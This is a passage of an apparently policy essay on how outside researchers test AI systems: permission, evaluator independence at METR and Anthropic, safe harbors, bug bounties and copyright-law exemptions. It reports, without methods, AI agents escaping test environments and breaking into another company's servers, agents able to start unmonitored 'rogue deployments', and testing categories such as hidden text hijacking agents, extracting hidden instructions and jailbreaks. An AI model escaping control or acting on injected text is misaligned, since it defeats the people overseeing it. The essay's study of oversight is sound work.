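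Companies could also let software sort the requests. In 2026 an AI system can read long proposals in seconds and pick out the few that need a lawyer. Sorting probably wouldn't have been enough for curl, because most of the reports that exhausted its team described real problems that somebody had to fix. Requests for permission are easier to handle. If a researcher has passed an identity check, pays for the account and wants to ask 500 harmless questions, the software could approve the study at once, as long as the company was willing to be bound by the approval. A company willing to do that might as well publish the conditions, so that researchers who meet them don't have to apply.

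Another possible reply to Geiger is that most researchers study a few large systems, so the number of operators hardly matters. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that most research of this kind concerned Meta's models, such as Llama 2, and OpenAI's, such as ChatGPT. If that is still roughly true, a researcher needs one or two agreements, not fifty, and good arrangements at a handful of companies would cover most current work. Those companies would have more researchers to answer, but they can also best afford to hire people to do it.

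The reply is a weaker guide to what researchers would study if they could. Researchers could test Llama without risking an account, and the same paper described OpenAI's enforcement as "often lax" and its models as popular and easy to use. Researchers were partly choosing models they could test. The shop's chatbot may have few outside testers because nobody at the shop can approve testing. If so, its absence from the literature is a poor reason to ignore it. An exemption without the authorization condition would let someone test that chatbot without fear of a section 1201 claim, even if the shop never replied.

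## Whether research by permission stays independent

An AI company could answer every researcher's email the same day and still decide who tests its system, what they test and what they may publish, even when the work might embarrass it. At the 2024 hearing, supporters of the exemption said that access goes mostly to a few well-connected laboratories and that having to negotiate with a company weakens a researcher's independence. Hiring more staff to answer researchers would not fix either problem.

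Whether research is independent depends on who chooses the tester, sets the scope of the test, controls publication, and can withdraw access. A researcher who opens an ordinary account and tests a chatbot without asking makes the first three decisions, but the company can still withdraw access. A researcher who needs permission may have to leave all four decisions to the company.

Any of these powers can mislead the public even if everything published is true. Suppose 20 teams want to test a bank's loan chatbot, and five of them would find that it gives worse advice to people with certain names. If all 20 publish, a quarter of the studies are unfavorable. If the bank blocks four of those five, readers see 16 studies, of which one, about 6 percent, is unfavorable. The bank could get a similar result by choosing teams with milder methods, by allowing only questions it had already checked, or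 by closing the accounts of teams whose early results looked bad. It might not have to use these powers, since a team that hopes to be invited back has a reason to ask gentler questions.

Research done without a company's permission has its own bias, because a study that finds a scandal is easier to publish than one that finds nothing. But the company doesn't control that bias, and other researchers can repeat the test.

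### Who gets invited

Longpre's complaint about "elite labs" concerned the access programs of 2024, but the most generous access since then has also gone to a small group. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and in October it began with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers of advanced AI might lose control of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

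A company that chooses its evaluators also chooses which subjects get close study. METR mostly studies loss of control, and SecureBio studies biological threats. These are sensible priorities for a company that builds very capable models, but no evaluator on this list mainly studies whether, for example, a chatbot gives Black borrowers worse advice.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, a consulting firm, doesn't fit this standard easily because it has a large customer relationship with Anthropic to protect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture already had the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation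 directly. It acknowledged in the same announcement that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, but said that neither source exists yet.

METR's finances are easier to defend. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones, although it uses a significant amount of free model access. The rule on employee donations used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said that METR was open to donations from individual employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives."

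Critics worry about friendships between researchers and AI company employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered conflicted. Ryan Greenblatt, who had employee-level access to Anthropic while at Redwood Research, now works at METR.

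Few people can judge the most advanced models, and many of them know each other. A company that picks from this group will seldom pick a stranger with a different idea of what to look for. This supports Longpre's complaint, though it doesn't show that METR has softened a finding.

### What they may test

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals." This is reasonable advice for a developer that wants useful results, but it also lets the developer decide which results would be meaningful.

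The company can also limit a test through what it supplies. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight." They could point out a weak argument in the report but had little chance of finding a problem that Anthropic had missed or left out.

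An evaluator who receives only a model may also miss faults in the finished product. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made this point about AI agents at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An agent combines a model with other software, which can change how the agent performs. Geiger had made a similar point about the online shop's chatbot.

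Negotiation is a problem even when the company agrees to everything, because the company learns about the tests in advance. Testing with invented users, which Elazari calls sock puppeting in the U.S. Copyright Office transcript, works best if the company believes the accounts belong to ordinary customers. If a researcher gives a bank a list of 12 test accounts, the bank could handle those accounts with special care, or correct only the chatbot's answers to the planned questions. People who read the study would have no way to know whether it had done either.

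The researcher could tell the bank to expect a test in March without identifying the accounts. But then the bank still couldn't distinguish the researcher from an attacker, and Reed wanted contact mainly so that it could.

Negotiation can also change a study before it starts. If the company's lawyer objects to one of ten questions, the researcher may drop it to save the other nine. The published paper will probably describe a study of nine questions and may not mention the tenth.

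### What they may publish

METR describes its terms with AI companies in some detail, so its reports show how much control the companies have had over publication. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who works at METR, listed what the public version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. Sato said none of the omissions affected the conclusions.

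In early 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies had no right to approve the final report, unlike in some earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently before it approved the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

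The companies could also redact non-public information, and METR mentioned the redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It said its need for "strong working relationships with companies" was one influence on these choices.

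Leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary caution, but a researcher who is more cautious about unflattering claims than flattering ones will make the company look better than the evidence warrants. Readers also lose out when researchers are reluctant to compare companies, since someone choosing between two companies' products mainly wants to know which is safer.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, which METR published in October. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some methodology after hearing its comments. This is good evidence of how Anthropic handled its veto power in this case, but it can't show how Anthropic would have treated a much harsher review.

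The terms Anthropic announced that month are better. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing the redacted content.

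METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

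Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to rivals. Readers also know that something is missing, which they might not have known under the pilot's terms. But they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity, had warned against this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment."

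A study of a loan chatbot would reveal far fewer trade secrets, because its evidence is questions and the answers any customer might receive. A bank might want to redact the study just as much, but it would have less excuse to do so.

### Who can end the work

Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The same objection applies to voluntary access in general. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, writes that companies have "voluntarily provided" some outside organizations with models before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says an independent evaluation gives a "snapshot" of a system. Because a snapshot soon goes out of date, an evaluator needs access again for each new model, and a company that dislikes a report can withhold it the next time.

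The law professor Evelyn Aswad asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. Judging by the four powers, the answer seems mixed. Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings and widened what METR can examine, but it still chooses its evaluators and apparently can still dismiss them. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

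A company can also limit what evaluators learn without restricting their access, because evaluators get much of the information they need from employees. Anthropic says it encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, conversations with METR became part of a dispute over three dismissals.

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The company brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, allegedly for passing confidential material to an outside safety group.

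Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the three fired researchers, denied mishandling sensitive information in an open letter a week later. Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said the stated reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, that "talking to METR" was his job, and that nobody gave him more details. They wrote in the letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

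OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three people it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but did not publicly say what information they had shared.

Without that detail, outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone for passing on secrets, even to an evaluator it invited, since the invitation doesn't cover every company document. Nothing in these accounts suggests that OpenAI interfered with METR's report on the break-in.

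The dismissals may still affect later evaluations. The three researchers feared that the way OpenAI talked about their departure had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, employees may now hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. This would be another chilling effect, but a section 1201 exemption couldn't help, because an employee's duty to keep secrets has nothing to do with access controls.

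### What only invited evaluators can find

Despite these limits, invited evaluators can find things that nobody else can. In METR's pilot, each company gave evaluators access to its most capable internal models and to the raw reasoning text those models produce before answering.

In another example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their testing environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credited the companies for reporting this but noted that outsiders had no way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened. An evaluator working inside one of the companies might have been able to.

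Invited evaluators also publish findings that companies would probably not welcome. METR's pilot concluded that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), though the agents could not make these highly robust. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

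Researchers who need a company's permission can still criticize it honestly. How often permission softens their criticism is harder to tell, because the public sees only what evaluators publish. METR has admitted leaving out some unflattering claims, which suggests that permission occasionally does soften criticism, at least in marginal cases.

Comparing invited tests with uninvited ones could help show whether research by permission stays independent, but METR's record offers little to compare. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including every report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. The three without company involvement all concern the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which researchers can download and run themselves. This pattern probably reflects METR's wish to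 see models early more than any fear of lawsuits, but other people would still have to do the uninvited tests of hosted American systems.

Only an invited evaluator can study a model that the company has not released. But an uninvited researcher can find bias in a public loan chatbot's answers by asking it a few hundred questions, and can use the results to check the findings of the company's chosen evaluators. A company that knows outsiders may do this has less to gain from choosing a friendly evaluator.

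### Compulsory audits

A law could take some of these powers away from companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or food supply chains. Illinois has gone further than any other state. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a law signed there in July 2026 will require large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028.

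A law that requires outside audits takes away a company's choice about whether to be tested, but the company may still choose the tester. Publicly traded American companies must have an outside firm audit their accounts, but a committee of the company's board picks the firm and the company pays it. If AI developers in Illinois hire their auditors the same way, an auditor who wants to be rehired will have some reason to be lenient.

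Financial law reduces this problem with rules on auditor independence and a national board that inspects the larger audit firms. The rules for AI evaluation are far less settled. Stanciuc reported in September 2026 that no standards existed for what evaluators inside a company may see or must report.

Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners are more independent than METR, because the government chooses them and a bank can't tell them to leave. But METR is more open, since it publishes its findings, while American bank examiners' reports are normally confidential.

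The table shows who holds each power under four arrangements, assuming that the company hires the auditor and that the tester in the last column has an exemption that doesn't require the operator's authorization.

| | Invited evaluator | Compulsory auditor | Government examiner | Uninvited tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Choosing the tester** | Company | Company, within legal limits | Government | Tester |
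| **Setting the scope** | Company and evaluator | Law, and perhaps the company's own safety plan | Government | Tester, but only for what users can reach |
| **Controlling publication** | Evaluator, subject to agreed redactions | Law | Government, which may keep results secret | Tester |
| **Withdrawing access** | Company | Company can change auditors but must have one | Government | Company can close the account |

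The scope of a compulsory audit may also depend on the company. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's law lets developers design their own risk practices and government bodies verify their claims, and that it inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. An auditor who checks a company against its own plan can find where the company didn't follow it. But if the plan never mentions discrimination in lending, the auditor may have nothing to check on that subject, and these laws mostly concern catastrophes.

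A government that chose the testers itself would have to draw on the same small field. One person who helped write *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI. That doesn't make their work unreliable, but a public agency would need competitive salaries and rules about such moves.

Anthropic aims to propose by December 15, 2026, how governments could support evaluators inside companies, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding would solve the problem of a company paying its own evaluator, but the company would still choose the evaluator unless someone else did, for example by assigning teams from a list of qualified groups. Even then, a graduate student who wanted to test a bank's chatbot would probably not be on the list.

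## Standing permissions, bounties and access programs

In a standing permission, often called a voluntary safe harbor, a company publishes rules for testing its AI systems and promises not to act against anyone who follows them. Researchers don't need an individual reply from the company, so even a graduate student whom no AI company would invite inside can test a chatbot with the company's consent. If 2,000 researchers each wanted to test 50 companies' chatbots, they would need 100,000 individual agreements or 50 standing permissions. If the companies all used the same text, each researcher would have to read it only once.

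Companies often combine a standing permission with an access program or a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report flaws. But a company can promise not to sue over research it doesn't pay for, and it can give researchers free credits without promising not to sue them or suspend their accounts.

### What the clauses do

In their 2024 paper, Longpre and colleagues drafted two model commitments for AI companies, a "legal safe harbor" against lawsuits and a "technical safe harbor" against suspended accounts. They wanted both because a company that has promised not to sue can still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

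The text covers research into any behavior of the AI system, including behavior the company's usage policy forbids. People who test guardrails need this because usage policies generally ban the requests they have to make. It would also cover a study of whether a chatbot gives some borrowers worse loan advice, which a text limited to security flaws would exclude.

Under the legal commitment, the company promises not to bring a section 1201 claim and declares that it considers the research authorized under the federal hacking law and similar state laws. It waives its own terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research. If someone else sues the researcher, the company will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

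Authorizing research protects researchers more than promising not to sue, which restrains only the company that makes the promise. Authorization can affect whether the test is illegal in the first place, because liability under both section 1201 and the hacking law depends on whether the tester had authority. A company can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, but the prosecutor would struggle to prove unauthorized access to a system whose operator had publicly invited people to test it.

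The waiver matters because operators' ordinary terms can forbid the same tests. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement bars customers from getting around rate limits or bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations." Without a waiver, a researcher who tested a guardrail would be in breach even if OpenAI had promised not to sue, and OpenAI could close the account on that basis.

The technical commitment is harder to keep because a company's software may suspend an account within seconds, whereas the company can take months to decide whether to sue, and by then it probably knows who the person was. Longpre and colleagues accepted that somebody would have to review the research, either in advance or after a suspension. They asked companies to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to hear appeals, and to restore accounts closed by mistake. Companies would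 also promise not to use the possibility that research might be against their interests as a reason to limit it.

Appeals would take much less staff time than individual permission. Suppose 5 percent of the 2,000 researchers lose an account each year, and each appeal takes three hours. The company would spend 300 hours a year on appeals, compared with 12,000 hours if every researcher sent it two requests for permission a year. Appeals would actually take more than 300 hours, because some suspended users who were not doing research would say that they were.

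In return, researchers would test only the listed systems, avoid other people's data, report flaws promptly and not disrupt the service. They would also keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use before the company repairs it. It makes less sense for a finding that a chatbot gives worse borrowing advice to people with certain names, because attackers can't use that information and it is of some use to borrowers.

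Somebody also has to decide whether the researcher acted in good faith. For Longpre and colleagues, the most important condition of the legal commitment was that the company should not have sole discretion over this. If a dispute reached court, researchers would have to justify their conduct, so a malicious user could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher.

### How far a company can be held to its promise

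HackerOne, which advises companies on safe harbor statements, describes such a statement as "a binding commitment." Whether a court would agree depends on the wording. If a company sued despite its promise, the researcher could argue that they had a contract, because the company offered protection to people who followed its rules and the researcher followed them. American courts can also enforce a promise without a contract when someone has reasonably relied on it. Both arguments are easier to make if the researcher read the statement before testing and kept a copy.

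If the company's claim depends on a lack of authorization, its published authorization is evidence against that claim, so the researcher might not need to prove that the promise was binding.

A promise gives the researcher much less protection if the company alone decides whether it applies. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic promises not to take legal action if the researcher, in Anthropic's "sole determination," made a good-faith effort. Courts in many states expect a company to use this kind of discretion honestly, so Anthropic probably couldn't call a careful test bad faith merely because it disliked the result. But the researcher might have to go through a lawsuit to establish that, which is what the promise is supposed to prevent.

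A company cannot waive claims that belong to other people, however it words its permission. As Longpre and colleagues noted, a company's safe harbor protects researchers from civil liability but not criminal liability. Some section 1201 violations are crimes if a person commits them willfully and for financial gain. In some places it is also a crime to knowingly make a model produce certain images, even with the company's permission. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to address these cases through statutes or policy statements.

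### From the 2024 proposal to a standard text

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that existing safe harbors covered mainly traditional security problems, such as getting into someone else's account. Meta and Anthropic kept sole discretion over who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their usage policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process. The team knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often.

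After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety, although Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still somewhat unclear. One company had therefore changed its policy because researchers had talked to it, even before Reed told the Copyright Office that better communication could solve such problems. The change applied to everyone who followed the rules, not just the people who had asked for it.

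That June, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. They noted that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research and pay for its results, but had not yet done the same for research on AI safety.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a later paper by Longpre and a larger group, made three proposals for handling flaws after they are found. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format. Developers would run disclosure programs that accepted many kinds of flaws, not only security holes, and protected the people who reported them. A shared center would pass reports to every company affected.

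A standard report on the loan chatbot might give the version of the model, the questions, the number of repetitions and the difference in the advice. An employee could then rerun the test without having to ask how it worked. The shared center would help with the problem Cohen described at the hearing, in which testers working for one company find a fault in another company's model. They could send one report, and the center would find everyone who uses the model. But a center that only passes on reports can't authorize the tests that produced them, so researchers would still need the safe harbors.

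HackerOne lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations behind its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text for AI research that it announced on January 20, 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts the text agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorized work. The text applies only to AI systems that the company owns or controls, so an online shop that adopted it could not give permission on behalf of the developer of its chatbot's model.

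Under HackerOne's guidance, a company should not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and the two sides should look to accepted practice if they disagree. This is closer to the 2024 proposal than to Anthropic's policy. A company also can't retroactively remove protection from research that is already covered.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

The table compares the 2024 proposal and HackerOne's text with the general policies of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's column is based on its bounty rules as of July 2024, and Anthropic's on the policy it last updated in February 2025.

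| | Longpre and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic | HackerOne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biased or harmful answers** | Yes | Yes for legal protection, generally no for rewards | No | Yes, on systems the company lists |
| **Who may take part** | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who follows the rules | Anyone who follows the rules, except people under US sanctions | Anyone testing in good faith |
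| **Testing expressly authorized** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Conflicting terms of service** | Company waives them for the research | Bounty rules take precedence | No waiver | Limited exemptions |
| **Suspended accounts** | Reasonable efforts to prevent and reverse suspensions | Not among the listed commitments | No commitment | Not among the announced commitments |
| **Judge of good faith** | Not the company alone | OpenAI publishes a definition | Anthropic alone | Not the company alone |
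| **Publication** | After an agreed period, usually 90 days | After OpenAI authorizes it, with a target of 90 days | After written notice from Anthropic | Depends on each company's program |

OpenAI's rules treat payment and permission separately. OpenAI will not pay for jailbreaks or for getting a model to say bad things, and researchers must report these through a separate form, not through the bounty. It still promises safe harbor protection for research on such "model issues" if the researcher follows the rules. A researcher testing ChatGPT for biased loan advice should therefore expect no money but probably has OpenAI's consent.

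It is less clear when that researcher could publish. OpenAI requires people to keep "vulnerability details" confidential until its security team authorizes their release. A bias statistic may not count as a vulnerability, but a careful researcher would email OpenAI to ask, and a standing permission is supposed to make that email unnecessary.

Anthropic's promise not to sue would not cover the same study of Claude, its chatbot, because the policy excludes adversarial testing of its models and problems with the content of their answers. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and other safety issues at a separate address, even though the promise does not cover the research behind them. The exclusion is not a threat to sue, and Anthropic's bug bounty lets accepted testers test its models, but someone who tests Claude without applying has no general promise to rely on.

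Under the same policy, researchers are asked to comply with all applicable laws. This resembles the condition that the Copyright Office dropped from its security research exemption in 2021. It is also slightly circular, because people mainly want a safe harbor when they aren't sure whether a test breaks the law, and under this policy a breach could be a reason to deny them that protection. Expressly authorizing the research, as OpenAI does, would remove much of the difficulty, since liability under the main laws at issue depends on authorization.

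Anthropic can also change the policy at any time. The earlier version still covers vulnerabilities that researchers have already disclosed, but someone who has finished testing and not yet sent the report has no such assurance, which is a good reason to report quickly.

None of the three current texts clearly protects researchers from account bans, although that protection was half of the 2024 proposal. The companies have adopted the other half, protection from lawsuits, which is less useful to the many researchers who fear a ban more than a lawsuit. A legal exemption would not have protected accounts either.

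In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026), Davidson, Burnat and colleagues compared the November 2025 terms of service of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They found that the restrictions on both researchers and ordinary users varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. A researcher who wants to ask all five companies' chatbots the same questions therefore has to check five sets of terms, and may have to design the study around the strictest.

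### Bounties for flaws and for bias

At the 2024 hearing, Cohen said that bounties and access programs, and the protections that came with them, were mainly for security testing. This is less true now. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It runs under the same rules as the security bounty, with some additions, and pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The safe harbor presumably applies too.

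The program mainly covers AI agents. For example, a tester can report hidden text that hijacks another person's agent if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also accepts reports of ways to evade account suspensions and answers that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning.

These categories include some of the methods whose legality was most disputed in 2024. NTIA thought that a researcher who made a chatbot disclose its hidden instructions had violated section 1201. OpenAI now invites reports of flaws that expose its proprietary information, so it has probably consented to some tests of this kind on its own products. Researchers who run those tests may no longer need an exemption.

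OpenAI invites people to report ways around a ban so that it can prevent them. This is of limited help to suspended researchers, because one who quietly opens a second account to finish a study of loan advice is using the flaw rather than reporting it.

Bias is not on the program's list. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and the report offers "actionable, discrete remediation steps." Biased loan advice can harm a borrower, but there may be no discrete step that corrects it. If a chatbot recommends a higher interest rate to people with certain names in 12 percent of conversations and to everyone else in 9 percent, the bias is the difference between those rates, and correcting any single answer wouldn't remove it. The company may have to retrain the model and then check that retraining hasn't made something else worse.

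OpenAI gives much the same reason in its older rules, which say that safety issues are usually not separate bugs that it can fix directly. This supports Reed, who told the Copyright Office that there were practical reasons for restricting bias bounties, not just a lack of effort. It is a reason not to pay for each report, but it doesn't justify withholding permission, because a company can let people study bias without deciding what each finding is worth.

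Organizations can run bias bounties if they limit the task. Kern, of the Copyright Office, said at the hearing that the Defense Department had held one, which she believed ended in February 2024. A contest with a fixed system, a fixed period and an agreed measure of bias avoids some of the difficulty, but it excludes researchers who want to use a different measure or who come forward after the contest ends.

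OpenAI pays more in its private biology program than in its public Safety Bug Bounty, and controls the testing more closely. In July, it raised the private program's reward for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the model's safeguards on all of the program's biosafety test questions, to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a nondisclosure agreement if accepted. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published method might help someone make a weapon. The same conditions would be much harder to justify for a study of loan advice.

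### Programs that give access

Supporters of the exemption also complained about the limits of access programs. Elazari told the Copyright Office that the programs were "really open to a selected few," and Geiger said they usually came with rules about which methods and systems researchers could use and what they could disclose.

OpenAI has since planned to reach far more researchers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the company will give 100,000 researchers free use of ChatGPT's advanced features, starting with 10,000 at a limited number of universities. The program is meant to help scientists do their own work with ChatGPT. Using it to analyze chemistry data doesn't require a safe harbor, but a sociologist who uses the same kind of account to probe the model's guardrails still needs to know whether OpenAI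 will allow it.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program is closer to what the supporters wanted. It offers subsidized credits for studying the responsible use of AI, its risks and its effects on society, and OpenAI says it is especially interested in researchers with limited money and institutional support. That partly answers Longpre's complaint about elite labs, at least as a statement of policy. But the credits don't raise the limits on how many requests a researcher can send. On its help page, OpenAI tells researchers whose work is held up by those limits to ask separately for an increase.

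Other programs offer more help to fewer people. OpenAI's fellowship for outside safety researchers provides a monthly stipend, computing support and mentoring from staff, but no access to internal systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. OpenAI also commissions tests from a network of vetted outsiders, some of whom may contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports.

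The claim that programs are open only to a few is therefore out of date for accounts and credits. It remains largely true of deeper access and of programs in which the company agrees in advance to tests of its safeguards. Many operators still have no program at all, as the survey by Piao and colleagues suggested.

### Who has adopted the standard texts

Elazari also claimed that companies had not broadly adopted standard safe harbor language even for security, where the idea was much older. The *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the makers of the automated testing tool pwnkit, offers a rough check. It covered the 590 HackerOne programs that a logged-in researcher could see and found that 171 of them, or 29 percent, had adopted HackerOne's standard safe harbor for security research, which dates from 2022.

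This is weak evidence, because the tool's makers did not publish their raw data and their page is dated five days before a rule change that it describes as already made. The other 71 percent may still offer protection, since many companies write their own promises. HackerOne says that most organizations with a disclosure program provide some kind of safe harbor. But Elazari's claim was about standard wording, and the figure suggests that it still held in 2026. The share among all companies is presumably lower, because the figure covers companies that had already invited outsiders to look for flaws.

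The low share is somewhat surprising because HackerOne now turns on the security text by default for every new program, and a company has to contact HackerOne to opt out. HackerOne recommends the AI text, but a company has to select it in its settings. Since fewer than a third of programs have the default text, most probably don't have the optional one.

HackerOne has not said publicly how many companies have adopted the AI text, and it named none in its January announcement. It listed Anthropic, Goldman Sachs, Uber and other organizations as customers, but customers don't have to adopt either text. A researcher can check whether a particular company has adopted the AI text by looking for a badge on the company's HackerOne page. CyberScoop observed that OpenAI and Anthropic had generally kept tighter control of their own research programs, and neither company responded to its request for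 comment.

Even with the badge, the researcher has to read the company's rules, because adopting a safe harbor doesn't change which systems a program covers. A bank could adopt the AI text and leave its loan chatbot out of its program. The rules may also forbid the researcher's method. pwnkit counted 131 programs that banned automated tools, 198 that discouraged or limited them, 259 that didn't mention them, and only two that expressly allowed them. These counts are approximate because they came from searching the policies for words such as "scanner." Most of the bans are probably aimed at software that scans websites for security holes, but a researcher who uses a short script to send several hundred questions about loans couldn't be sure the bans don't cover it.

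Reed said in 2024 that industry could probably solve the researchers' problem faster than government. HackerOne's text was ready 21 months after the hearing, and a customer can now adopt it by changing a setting. The bank would also have to add its chatbot to the list, and its lawyers would no doubt want to read the text first. That is still far less work than negotiating with each researcher, so a company that already uses HackerOne can't easily cite the number of researchers as a reason to refuse permission.

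## What computer security and social media research show

Security researchers had to deal with software companies long before AI testing began, and social media researchers depended for years on data that companies chose to share. Security researchers in the United States eventually got an exemption from section 1201, and the European Union gave social media researchers a legal right to data. These two fields offer the best available evidence of how voluntary arrangements between researchers and companies work with and without a law supporting them, although neither field closely resembles AI testing.

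### Permission in the 1998 law

Congress put something close to Reed's suggestion into section 1201 from the start. The permanent exception for security testing covers only work done "with the authorization of the owner or operator" of the computer. Rapid7 (2017), a security company that campaigned for a broader rule, called the exception "quite limited," partly because researchers needed permission in advance. Someone testing their own laptop could perhaps argue that they had authorized themselves, but someone testing a chatbot hosted on a company's servers could not.

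The permanent exception for encryption research instead requires researchers to make "a good faith effort to obtain authorization" before they circumvent anything, but it can still apply if the owner refuses or never answers. This is roughly a compromise between Reed and his critics, since researchers have to ask but the company can't block the work by ignoring them. The exception covers only encryption research, so it doesn't help someone studying bias, but it means Congress has already written such a rule into the same law.

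An early dispute showed that permission to test may not include permission to publish. In 2000, a music and technology industry group publicly invited people to try to remove the digital watermarks it had developed to protect songs. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues succeeded, but gave up the prize money because claiming it meant keeping their methods secret. Shortly before they were due to present a paper in April 2001, they received a letter warning that publication would go beyond the terms of the invitation and could expose them to claims under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They withdrew the paper, went to court, and presented it at another conference that August. The industry said it had never intended to sue.

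### The exemption of 2015 and its widening

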